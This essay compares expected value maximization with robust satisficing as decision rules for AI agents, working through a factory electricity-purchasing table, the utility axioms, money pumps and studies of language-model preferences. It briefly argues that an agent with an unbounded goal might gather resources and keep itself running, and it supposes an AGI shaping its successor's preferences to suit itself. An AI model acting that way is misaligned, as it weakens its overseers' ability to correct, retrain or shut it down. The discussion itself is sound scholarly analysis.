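# Robust satisficing and expected value maximization as designs for advanced AI agents

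## Two ways to choose when the probabilities are unclear

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among an agent's options, given some account of how each might turn out. Under expected utility maximization, the best-known rule, the agent gives every possibility a probability, averages each option's results weighted by those probabilities, and takes the option with the highest average. Robust satisficing is a rival rule that developed in engineering and long-term policy analysis. The agent sets a standard of "good enough" and takes the option that meets it across the widest range of possibilities, without first deciding how probable each possibility is.

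An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by acting. It may place orders, write and run code, or direct other systems, often with nobody approving each step. The outcomes of its actions are rarely certain, and more than one option usually looks sensible, so its design must include some way of choosing. This may be a formula its developers wrote or a tendency it acquired in training. Either way, every copy of the system has the same disposition, which is a good reason to pick it deliberately. As early as 1955, the economist Herbert Simon suggested in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that a survey of possible definitions of rationality might guide the design of computing equipment.

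A decision rule is only part of an agent, and an agent with a harmful goal is still dangerous even if its decision rule is excellent. *Decision Theory*, by Steele and Stefánsson, describes normative decision theory as the study of what conditions an agent's preferences should satisfy, leaving aside whether its desires are appropriate or its beliefs reasonable.

### Expected value and expected utility

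Suppose an AI agent buys electricity for a factory. It can buy at the daily market price (option A), sign a contract whose price can vary within limits (B), or sign a fixed-price contract (C). Its developers have described four scenarios for the coming year. A scenario is one fully specified way the world might be, in which each option has a definite payoff. The payoffs are savings against last year's bill, in thousands of dollars.

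| | Scenario 1: cheap power | Scenario 2: normal year | Scenario 3: tight supply | Scenario 4: severe shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Option A | 100 | 100 | 20 | −200 |
| Option B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Option C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For A, that is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × (−200), or 50 + 30 + 3 − 10 = 73. The same calculation gives 62 for B and 40 for C, so an agent that maximizes expected value chooses A and buys at the market price.

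Expected utility is the same average taken over utilities, which are numbers that encode the agent's preferences, including its attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) breaks the theory into three parts: a utility function u that gives each consequence a number, a probability function p that gives each event a number between 0 and 1, and a norm for combining them. If an option g leads to consequence xᵢ when event Eᵢ occurs, then

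EU(g) = p(E₁)u(x₁) + p(E₂)u(x₂) + … + p(Eₙ)u(xₙ),

and the agent should prefer the option with the larger total.

Using utilities instead of payoffs lets a maximizer be cautious. If the factory's owner regards a dollar lost as three times as bad as a dollar saved is good, the −200 in the table becomes −600, A's average falls to 53, and the maximizer signs contract B. The two designs therefore differ over what to do about the row of probabilities, not over whether to be cautious. To focus on that difference, this section treats the payoffs in the table as utilities, so that expected value and expected utility coincide.

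### From risk to deep uncertainty

A's lead depends heavily on the 5% probability of a severe shortage. Moving one percentage point of probability from scenario 1 to scenario 4 lowers A's expected value by 3 points and B's by only 0.4, so A's 11-point advantage disappears once the shortage has a probability of about 9%. (Taking the extra probability from the other three scenarios in proportion gives almost the same figure.) With equal probabilities on all four scenarios, A averages 5 and B 52.5. If the 5% comes from long records of a stable market, the agent can rely on it. If it is a guess about a market whose regulations changed last month, few analysts could defend 5% against 10%, yet A has the higher expected value at 5% and B has the higher expected value at 10%.

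Decision theorists have long distinguished risk from uncertainty. In R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 taxonomy, an agent decides under risk when each possible outcome has a known probability, and under uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown or not even meaningful. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* also counts a decision as made under risk if the agent deems it suitable to act as if it knew the probabilities. Much of the dispute over the two designs is about when acting this way is suitable. An expected value maximizer can treat any case of uncertainty as one of risk by using its best guess at the probabilities. Defenders of robust satisficing think this is sometimes a mistake.

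*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) offers modellers who advise governments a finer scale of uncertainty, from complete determinism, an ideal nobody attains, to total ignorance.

- **Statistical uncertainty** is uncertainty that statistics can describe adequately. Measurement error is the standard case. Relying on it presupposes that the model describes the real system reasonably well, and that the data come from circumstances like those in which the model will operate.
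- **Scenario uncertainty** leaves the analyst with a range of possible outcomes but too poor a grasp of the mechanisms behind them to give any one outcome a probability.
- **Recognized ignorance** goes deeper. The analyst knows neither the relationships at work nor their statistical properties, and has only a weak scientific basis for writing scenarios at all.
- **Total ignorance** is the state of not even knowing what one does not know.

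The factory's agent could face all of these at once. Ordinary price swings with the weather are statistical uncertainty, and the effect of a new market regulation may be scenario uncertainty. Its developers may know that automated trading will change the market but not how, and the table may be missing a fifth column that nobody has thought of. A missing column is a problem for both designs, because each works from a list of possibilities that somebody has drawn up. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical examination of robust satisficing, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise the possibility that options which do acceptably across the known scenarios are also more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones. They are unsure whether to endorse this argument, and the table can't show whether it is right.

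Walker and colleagues argue that very uncertain situations call for either robust plans, which succeed in a variety of circumstances, or adaptive plans, which the planner can easily change along the way. They contrast Captain Cook, who could chart a straight course around the globe years in advance, with Lewis and Clark, who knew they would meet forks in the road in the unexplored American West but could not predict where or what kind.

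The lower part of the scale is usually called deep uncertainty. RAND, the research institute that developed the simulation-based method called Robust Decision Making, uses the term on its page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the right models, the probability distributions, or the value of the outcomes. Disagreement about values is a separate problem, so here the term covers only cases where the evidence does not support one probability distribution or one agreed model.

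When probabilities are unclear, an agent can still use them by keeping a set of priors, meaning all the probability distributions that its evidence does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the idea with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is one third, but the probability of black can be anything from zero to two thirds, so the set contains every distribution within those limits.

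Most people treat the two kinds of probability differently. They would rather win $100 on red than on black, and would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution explains both preferences, because the first requires the probability of black to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third. A defender of expected utility can call this pattern an error, and a defender of sets of priors can reply that people are responding sensibly to how little they know about black and yellow.

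For the factory, suppose the evidence allows the probability of a severe shortage to be anything from 1% to 20%, with the probability of scenario 1 changing to keep the total at 100%. As a severe shortage becomes more likely, A's expected value falls from 85 to 28 and B's from 63.6 to 56, while C's stays at 40. If the agent requires an expected payoff of at least 50, B meets the requirement on every prior in the set, but A fails once the probability of a severe shortage exceeds about 13%. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level to Walker and colleagues' scale, between statistical and scenario uncertainty, for cases like this where the agent can construct imprecise probabilities but not precise ones. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the range, and the choice can change how the options compare. With an upper limit of 8%, A would have a higher expected value than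 B on every prior.

### Three meanings of satisficing

The word "satisficing" causes much confusion because writers use it for a way of searching, a moral or rational permission, and a way of ranking options.

Simon's 1955 paper describes satisficing as a way to search, using the example of a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one after another, and he may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He takes the first that reaches his acceptable price, which Simon calls the aspiration level. Where an option has several possible outcomes, Simon's basic procedure accepts it only if all of them are satisfactory. An agent using that procedure on the factory's table, with an aspiration level of 30, would reject A, whose payoffs include 20 and −200. It would accept B or C, whichever it examined first, without looking at the other. With an aspiration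 level of 50, it would reject every option. Simon's remedy is to let the aspiration level fall as the search proves difficult, and C becomes acceptable when the level reaches 40.

The reason to search this way is that it saves computation. Simon tried the approach on two chess positions in which the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, allowed about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and found that he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. Using an aspiration level can also be compatible with maximizing. Simon's appendix shows that a seller who knew the probabilities of future offers could set each day's acceptance price to maximize the expected sale price. Each day's price should be the amount the seller can expect to get by waiting.

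In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) find that under risk, Simon's method is typically inferior to optimizing. But it can outperform more complex strategies when nobody can determine the optimal action, either because the list of possibilities is incomplete or because the problem is too large to compute.

The philosopher Michael Slote meant something more contentious by "satisficing". His lecture in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values also features a house seller, who wants a good or satisfactory price rather than the best one. Simon's seller settles because waiting is risky and information is scarce. On Slote's view, as Mogensen and Thorstad explain it, settling can be rational even when the seller knows of a higher price, could get it with no extra effort, and would prefer it. If the factory's agent is certain that it is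 in scenario 1, and 60 is good enough, Slote's principle permits it to choose B, which yields 70, over A, which yields 100. Whatever its merits as an account of human rationality, the principle is incomplete as a design for a machine, because it permits both A and B and the developers still have to decide which one the agent takes.

Robust satisficing compares all the options at once, so the order of search doesn't matter. The agent chooses the option that meets a fixed threshold in the most scenarios, where the threshold is the payoff, or expected payoff, that counts as good enough. With a threshold of 50, A is good enough in two of the four scenarios, B in three and C in none, so the agent chooses B. With a set of priors, as above, it can count the priors on which each option's expected payoff reaches the threshold.

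Robust satisficing still maximizes the range of possibilities in which the result is acceptable, though Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as maximization only in a shallow sense. They also point out that robust satisficing need not share the awkward part of Slote's view. Developers can treat it as a necessary but not sufficient condition on a good choice. When several options are acceptable across equally wide ranges of possibilities, the agent then decides between them on other grounds and discards any option that another beats outright. A and B tie in this way at a threshold of 60, where each is good enough in two scenarios.

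### The same table under four rules

Two further rules use no probabilities. Maximin selects the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are −200 for A, 30 for B and 40 for C, so a maximin agent chooses C, the fixed-price contract. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an option's payoff in a scenario and the best payoff available in that scenario. The best available payoffs are 100, 100, 50 and 40, so the regrets are 0, 0, 30 and 240 for A, 30, 40, 0 and 10 for B, and 60, 60, 10 and 0 for C. The largest regrets are 240, 40 and 60 respectively, so a minimax regret agent chooses B.

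| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the best guess (higher is better) | 73 | 62 | 40 | A |
| Scenarios with a payoff of at least 50 (higher is better) | 2 | 3 | 0 | B |
| Maximin: worst payoff (higher is better) | −200 | 30 | 40 | C |
| Minimax regret: largest regret (lower is better) | 240 | 40 | 60 | B |

Expected value maximization is fragile here because its choice depends on the 5% figure, and robust satisficing has an equivalent weakness because its choice depends on the threshold. If the threshold drops from 50 to 40, C passes in all four scenarios and is chosen. If it rises to 80, A is chosen because no other option ever reaches 80. B is the sole choice only for thresholds above 40 and up to 50. A developer who distrusts the maximizer's probabilities therefore has to ask whether the threshold is better justified. Sometimes it is, as when a factory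 has to meet a loan payment set by its lender.

Counting scenarios also ignores the size of gains and losses. If B's payoff in the severe shortage were −10,000 instead of 30, B would still pass in three of the four scenarios. The robust satisficer would sign a contract that might bankrupt its owner, while the expected value maximizer, using the same 5% probability, would refuse it. Developers could add a second, lower threshold that no option may breach in any scenario, but they would have to justify that number too.

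A subtler worry is that counting every scenario equally looks much like giving each the same probability. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this point to a 1972 paper by Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues, who noted that their own robustness measure was equivalent to maximizing expected utility with equal probabilities, where an acceptable result has utility 1 and any other has utility 0. In the factory's table, the weights make no difference at a threshold of 50, because B is good enough in every scenario where A is, and also in scenario 3. When each option is good enough in some scenario where the other isn't, the choice can depend on the weights.

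Maximin has the opposite fault to scenario counting, because it compares options only by their worst payoffs. C beats B by 10 in the severe shortage and trails it by 30, 20 and 10 in the other scenarios. A maximin agent would still choose C if B's payoffs in scenarios 1 to 3 were a thousand times larger. The Hurwicz criterion softens this by taking a weighted average of each option's best and worst payoffs. The agent chooses C if the best payoff gets less than a quarter of the weight, A if it gets more than about 88%, and B in between. Another way to soften maximin is to use a set of priors and compare each option's lowest expected payoff. If the probability of the severe shortage can be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the lowest expected payoffs are 28 for A, 56 for B and 40 for C, so the agent chooses B. The severe shortage still counts against A, but the agent no longer acts as if it were certain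 to happen.

Minimax regret depends on which options are available. Adding an option D that yields 0 in scenarios 1 to 3 and 130 in the severe shortage raises the best available payoff in scenario 4 from 40 to 130. The largest regret is then 100 for B, 90 for C and 100 for D. The agent switches from B to C, although neither option has changed and it does not choose D. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to the effect of a spoiler candidate in an election. They object to the common practice in Robust Decision Making of defining "satisfactory" as low regret, and recommend a threshold that does not depend on which options are available. With a fixed threshold of 50, D is satisfactory in one scenario, while A, B and C are still satisfactory in two, three and none, so the agent keeps B.

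## The case for expected utility maximization

The factory's table gives no reason to prefer one rule to another, since each rule picks the option that scores best by its own measure. Defenders of expected utility maximization instead list a few conditions that an agent's preferences should meet in any decision, and prove that an agent meeting all of them chooses as if it maximized expected utility. Decision theorists call these proofs representation theorems. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, an overview of the field, describes them as the most compelling argument for the rule.

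### Four axioms and a theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known representation theorem in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. In the usual notation, L ≽ M means that the agent finds L at least as good as M, and L ≻ M means that it strictly prefers L. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N gives the agent L with probability p and N otherwise, where p is strictly between 0 and 1. The axioms are:

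- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The agent can compare everything.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are probabilities p and q such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N. The agent will risk N for a high enough chance of L, but not for just any chance.
- Independence: if L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N for every p and N. Mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves the preference as it was.

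An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value of u.

The factory's payoffs illustrate how to construct the utilities in the theorem. The best payoff, 100, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, −200, gets a utility of 0. To find the utility of 40, we offer the agent a choice between 40 for certain and a lottery that yields 100 with probability p and −200 otherwise. Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that some p makes the agent indifferent, and that p is the utility of 40. Independence then lets the agent replace the 40 in any lottery with this equivalent lottery. If p is 0.9, a lottery with even chances of 100 and 40 becomes one with a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 chance of 100 and a 0.05 chance of −200. Every lottery over the factory's payoffs reduces in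 this way to a chance of the best payoff, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

An agent that cared only about average savings would be indifferent at p = 0.8, because 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. Holding out for 0.9 shows some aversion to risk, which the theorem permits. The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints is arbitrary because, as Steele and Stefánsson explain, any other utility function for the same preferences has the form a·u + b, where a > 0.

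Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, but an agent in an unfamiliar market doesn't know the probabilities it faces. Leonard Savage dropped this requirement in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His agent chooses among acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world, like the rows of the factory's table without the probabilities. If its preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, the agent ranks acts by their expected utility under some probability function and some utility function. We can infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, if it would rather bet on a severe shortage than on drawing the one marked ball from an urn of twenty, for the same prize, its probability for the shortage is above 5%.

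Under the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence, a choice between two acts should depend only on the states in which their results differ. The common preferences about Ellsberg's urn violate this principle. Most people's preference between the red bet and the black bet reverses when yellow is made a winning color for both, even though this changes both bets in the same way.

### What it costs to break the axioms

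Someone who doubts the axioms may still be persuaded by what can happen to an agent that violates them. Suppose an agent compares contracts two at a time and prefers whichever does better in most scenarios. Contract X saves 30, 20 and 10 in scenarios 1, 2 and 3, Y saves 20, 10 and 30, and Z saves 10, 30 and 20. The agent prefers X to Y because X does better in scenarios 1 and 2, Y to Z because Y does better in 1 and 3, and Z to X because Z does better in 2 and 3.

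If a broker charges 1 for each exchange, an agent holding Y pays 1 to swap it for X, 1 to swap X for Z, and 1 to swap Z for Y. It then has its original contract back and is 3 poorer. After ten rounds it has lost 30, the most that Y could save. This is a money pump, and Steele and Stefánsson trace an early version to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson and colleagues.

Robust satisficing with a fixed threshold avoids this problem because it ranks contracts by the number of scenarios in which each is acceptable, and such a ranking cannot be circular. But it can violate independence. The factory agent requires an expected payoff of 50, so it prefers B to A when the probability of a severe shortage could be anything from 1% to 20%. If there is also a 30% chance that a regulator will cancel whatever the agent chooses, leaving savings of 0, B's expected payoff falls to between 39 and 44.5, which is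 always below the threshold. A's expected payoff is 59.5 when the probability of a shortage is 1%, and it stays above 50 until that probability passes about 5.5%. The agent therefore switches to A, even though the regulator is equally likely to cancel either option.

If the regulator leaves the deal alone, the agent prefers B again and will pay a fee of 1 to switch, although it could have had B for free. An agent that foresaw this could choose B at the start, but only by overriding its own ranking at that moment. A defender of the agent can reply that trying the bold option makes sense when a cautious one can no longer reach the target, but this reply is only as strong as the case for setting the target at 50.

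### Best guesses from thin evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a long-run argument, separate from the representation theorems. If the probabilities in the factory's table are right and each year is independent, 400 years of buying at the market price will almost certainly save more in total than 400 years of contract B. A widely used AI system could make 400 such choices in a morning. The argument is weaker for copies of one system, though, because they may all be buying in the same market, and one severe shortage would hit them together. It also assumes that the 5% probability is right.

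In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome advises staying with expected value and estimating probabilities as well as one can, even when there is little basis for them. He argues that the theory is well founded and that a lack of firm numbers is no reason to abandon it. On this view, an agent with a poor estimate should try to improve it, because switching to a rule that ignores probabilities discards whatever the agent does know.

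Defenders of expected utility maximization argue that an agent with thin evidence should spread its weight over several models, and that a wide prior over models already builds in caution. They are responding to the worry that an agent whose best guess is a 5% chance of a severe shortage will buy at the market price as confidently as if it had a century of records. Suppose the factory's agent gives a weight of one half to a model in which the probability of a severe shortage is 5%, and a quarter each to models in which it is 10% and 20%. Its overall probability is then 10%. If the additional 5 percentage points come from scenario 1, A is worth 58 and B is worth 60, so the agent signs B.

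Having weights also lets the agent calculate how much more information is worth, which it could not do using a rule without probabilities. If it could learn which model was right before choosing, it would take A under the 5% model for 73, and B under the other two for 60 and 56. The weighted average is 65.5, which is 5.5 more than it expects from choosing without that information, so learning the answer is worth up to $5,500.

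But disagreement between the models does not contribute to this caution, and whoever sets their weights decides how cautious the agent is. If two equally weighted models put the probability of a shortage at 1% and 9%, the average is 5%, and the agent buys at the market price just as it would if both models gave 5%.

### Would a capable AI end up maximizing anyway?

Some writers on AI have turned the money pump from advice into a prediction. If competitive pressure makes every capable system an expected utility maximizer in the end, there is little point in designing it to be anything else. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs this argument, which draws on Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to a human's. The premises are:

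- Exploitability: an agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGI acts as if it maximized expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

If agents that violate the axioms of expected utility theory can be exploited (exploitability), and AGI will avoid being exploitable (avoidance), then AGI will satisfy the axioms. By the representation theorem, it will therefore act as if it maximizes expected utility. A third premise, informativeness, is that this conclusion is useful for predicting how AGI will behave. Bales rejects all three premises.

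The argument from exploitability does not support the continuity axiom, because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate it. An agent might prefer L to M and M to N, but accept no risk of N, however small, for the sake of L. It would pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of N, and the same penny to escape a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. That may be unwise, but the penny reduces the risk, so the agent is not guaranteed a loss. Some designers want an agent to violate continuity in this way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving a human's shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task can outweigh it.

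The argument that advanced AI agents will avoid money pumps is that developers, market selection and AI systems that help build other AI systems will all push toward competence, and an agent that falls for money pumps is not very competent. Bales answers that immunity has drawbacks as well as benefits. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like those over the three contracts above, yet companies with boards survive in ruthless markets. A money pump harms an agent only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the trades. Agents that satisfy every axiom can still be exploited through fraud and threats.

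The effort an agent spends making its preferences consistent could go into understanding the market instead, and exact maximization is computationally intractable when the agent's picture of the world is detailed. Bales adds that an AGI with circular preferences might help train its successor. If the successor has consistent preferences, it will sometimes pay to exchange one thing for another that the AGI likes less, so the AGI has a reason not to make the successor's preferences consistent.

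These objections still allow a weaker prediction, that pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AGI toward approximating an expected utility maximizer, mainly in situations that it meets often or in which others are likely to exploit it. Bales also accepts that the model could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. Developers therefore still have a real choice of decision rule, though a rule that steadily loses money in everyday trading may not last.

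### Agents that cannot compare everything

Some rivals to expected utility maximization give up completeness. For example, an agent with a set of priors might prefer one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility on every prior. If its priors put the probability of a severe shortage anywhere from 1% to 20%, this agent prefers B to C but cannot rank A against B. This differs from indifference, because adding a dollar to A would lead an indifferent agent to choose A, while this agent still could not rank them.

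A gap of this kind exposes the agent to a different money pump. Suppose it holds A and accepts a swap for B, since B is not worse. It then swaps B for A minus a fee of 1, because it cannot rank those two either. It ends up with A minus the fee, which is worse than A on every prior.

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can protect itself with a simple policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the agent refuses to trade B for A minus the fee, so it avoids the sure loss without deciding whether A or B is better.

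However, the policy needs a memory that all copies of the agent share. Otherwise, if one copy makes the first swap and another makes the second, neither detects the loss. Two copies with the same preferences and options may also choose differently because their histories differ, which makes the system harder to test. Taken literally, the policy can also block good choices. Suppose new evidence lowers the upper limit on the probability of a severe shortage from 20% to 8%. A minus the fee now beats B on every prior, but the policy still forbids the agent to take it because the agent once turned down A. Developers would have to write an exception for new evidence.

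Each refusal also makes the agent look more like one with complete preferences, since it acts as if it preferred B to A minus the fee. Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AGI behaves, but does not try to settle this.

People have gaps in their preferences too. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, with no option to say the answers are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between answers she can't compare will look irrational to the system that learns from her, because she may pick differently each time. An agent that assumes completeness will mistake the gaps in her preferences for errors.

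### What the utilities are about

Even if an agent satisfies every axiom, the theorem implies little about its behavior until someone specifies what its utilities are about. Bales illustrates this with an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. The agent looks like the victim of a money pump, but it may value a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3. In that case, it got something it preferred each time it paid. An observer can describe any behavior as maximizing utility by assigning a positive utility to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.

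Broome makes a similar argument for a better purpose in his defense of transitivity, which Steele and Stefánsson discuss. He argues that if the alternatives change how an agent sees an option, the description of the option should include that fact. Allowing more of this detail in descriptions means the axioms rule out fewer patterns of preference.

If an agent's utilities attach to resources such as money, paying fees for three pointless swaps is a loss, and the theorem constrains the agent's behavior to some extent. Such utilities can also make the agent cautious, as with constant absolute risk aversion. If they attach to outcomes, such as the factory having power all year, the fees matter only if they put the power at risk. An agent with utilities for actions might keep a promise whatever the consequences, and one with utilities for whole histories might prefer histories with a lot of trading.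 All four agents maximize expected utility, so knowing only that an agent does this would not tell a developer which kind it is.

The scope of the utility function matters as well. Bales gives the example of a function that awards 1 for each chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. One could argue that an agent with this function would try to gather resources and stay in operation, because both lead to more wins. A utility function confined to one factory's electricity bill for one year gives an agent much less reason to do either. So some of what people fear in a maximizer comes from its goal, and changing the decision rule alone would not remove it.

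### Do language models behave this way?

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so whether such models act like expected utility maximizers is a question for experiment. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is

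P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The better the fit, the closer a model's choices are to a single scale of value.

The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, and the utility of a lottery came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were alarming. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The method makes the models look more consistent than they are, because it pools answers from both orders of presentation and so counts a model that always picks the first option as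 indifferent rather than inconsistent.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the orderly rankings and then tested whether models act on them. Across seven models and four kinds of outcome, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models next wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose winning entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Blind language-model judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Urging the model to try hard raised quality in 25 of the 28, so the judges could detect better work. A stable ranking of outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a model will work toward the outcomes it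 ranks highest.

The rankings look less orderly under a harder test. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote stronger and weaker versions of statements from the 2025 study to make 100 seven-step "ladders". They had models compare each step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model's values are coherent, it should choose a better version over a given fixed statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves of these choice rates met that standard, although the models ordered the steps correctly 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly. Larger models did not reliably do better. Reasoning before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, raising the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%.

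The standard is strict, since a curve fails if it dips even slightly at any point. But a model that ignores the changes entirely passes, because its curve is flat. Ajayi and colleagues found that the choices generally rose with the steps, so a utility function describes these models roughly, though not exactly.

Results on risk depend on how the experimenter asks. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested the four axioms directly and found that models complied more when they reasoned first. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, accepted gambles almost exactly when their expected value exceeded the sure amount. But the tests of continuity and independence told the models to maximize money, so those scores partly measure arithmetic. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) had twelve models choose between investments by producing a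 single token, the smallest unit of text a model generates, which left no room for reasoning. All twelve were averse to risk. Their rankings were almost perfectly transitive, but how strongly they preferred an option changed when it moved to another place on the menu or when a clearly inferior third option was added.

Models also tend to avoid bets with unknown probabilities. Tak and colleagues gave models a choice between a bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and the same bet on an urn with an unknown mixture. Most models they tested chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people do. Because red was always the winning color, an expected utility maximizer who thought the unknown urn held fewer red balls than black could make the same choice. The models' choices would show a violation of Savage's axioms only if the models also preferred the known urn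 when black was the winning color.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that models' choices between pairs of wrongdoings often fit no single ranking. Models' probability estimates can also be inconsistent. Suppose a model gives a stock a 60% chance of rising and a 50% chance of not rising. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the stock rises, and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Together these bets lose 10 cents whatever happens, which makes them a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about events built from stock returns and computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against their answers. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times worse.

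Developers can train some of this away. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) suggests penalizing a model during training according to how far its answers depart from the axioms, which requires no knowledge of the right answers. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to match preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched them closely. The first method makes a model coherent without specifying what its goals should be, and Andrews warns that a model satisfying every axiom could still have a terrible prior and a terrible utility function.

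## The case for robust satisficing

The case for robust satisficing starts from the fact that two agents can satisfy the axioms even if one puts the chance of a severe shortage at 5% and the other at 20%. When the evidence allows a range of estimates, the plan that is best on the agent's best guess may be poor or even disastrous on other estimates in the range. Mogensen and Thorstad identify this as the main worry behind the method, and they raise it against Broome's advice to make a best guess and maximize expected value.

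Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, illustrate the danger with the 2008 financial crisis. Banks sold bundles of subprime loans as high-quality assets by assuming that defaults were uncorrelated, although nobody knew the correlation. A large bundle loses a predictable share of its value if borrowers default independently, but it can lose most of its value if a fall in house prices makes them default together. Spreading probability over several possible correlations, as a defender of expected utility would recommend, would have helped, but the banks had little basis for choosing those probabilities either.

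When probabilities are unavailable, Schwartz and colleagues recommend robust satisficing. Someone saving for retirement, for example, would choose the investments that would produce $1 million under the widest range of conditions, rather than those with the highest expected return. The approach can be useful even when probabilities are available. Several options often have expected values that differ by less than the error in the estimates, yet some of them do much better than others when things go wrong.

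### Robust Decision Making, step by step

RAND's Robust Decision Making turns this idea into a procedure. Analysts simulate many possible futures rather than agreeing on a forecast first. They look for the conditions under which each plan fails, and only then ask how likely those conditions would have to be to change the decision. In an early example, *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) ask whether governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission energy, or both.

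The procedure needs a model that links actions to results. Robalino and Lempert simulated a world economy of many producers, each choosing among high-emission energy such as coal, medium-emission energy such as gas, and low-emission energy such as renewables. Producers differ in how they weigh cost against performance and in how much they dislike risk. They learn how well a new technology works by asking others who have used it, and its cost falls as more of them adopt it:

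C = C₀ × N^(−β),

where C₀ is the cost of the first unit, N is the number of units adopted so far, and β is the strength of the effect. If β is 0.2, a tenfold rise in adoption cuts the cost by about 37%. Early adopters therefore benefit everyone who follows, so a subsidy that encourages them might pay for itself.

The analyst also needs candidate strategies, which can adapt to events. The carbon tax in this study starts at $100 a ton, rises by 5% a year, and drops back to $100 if the world economy stops growing. The subsidy covers 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends when that technology reaches half the market, or after 15 years if it still has less than a fifth. The third strategy combines the tax and the subsidy.

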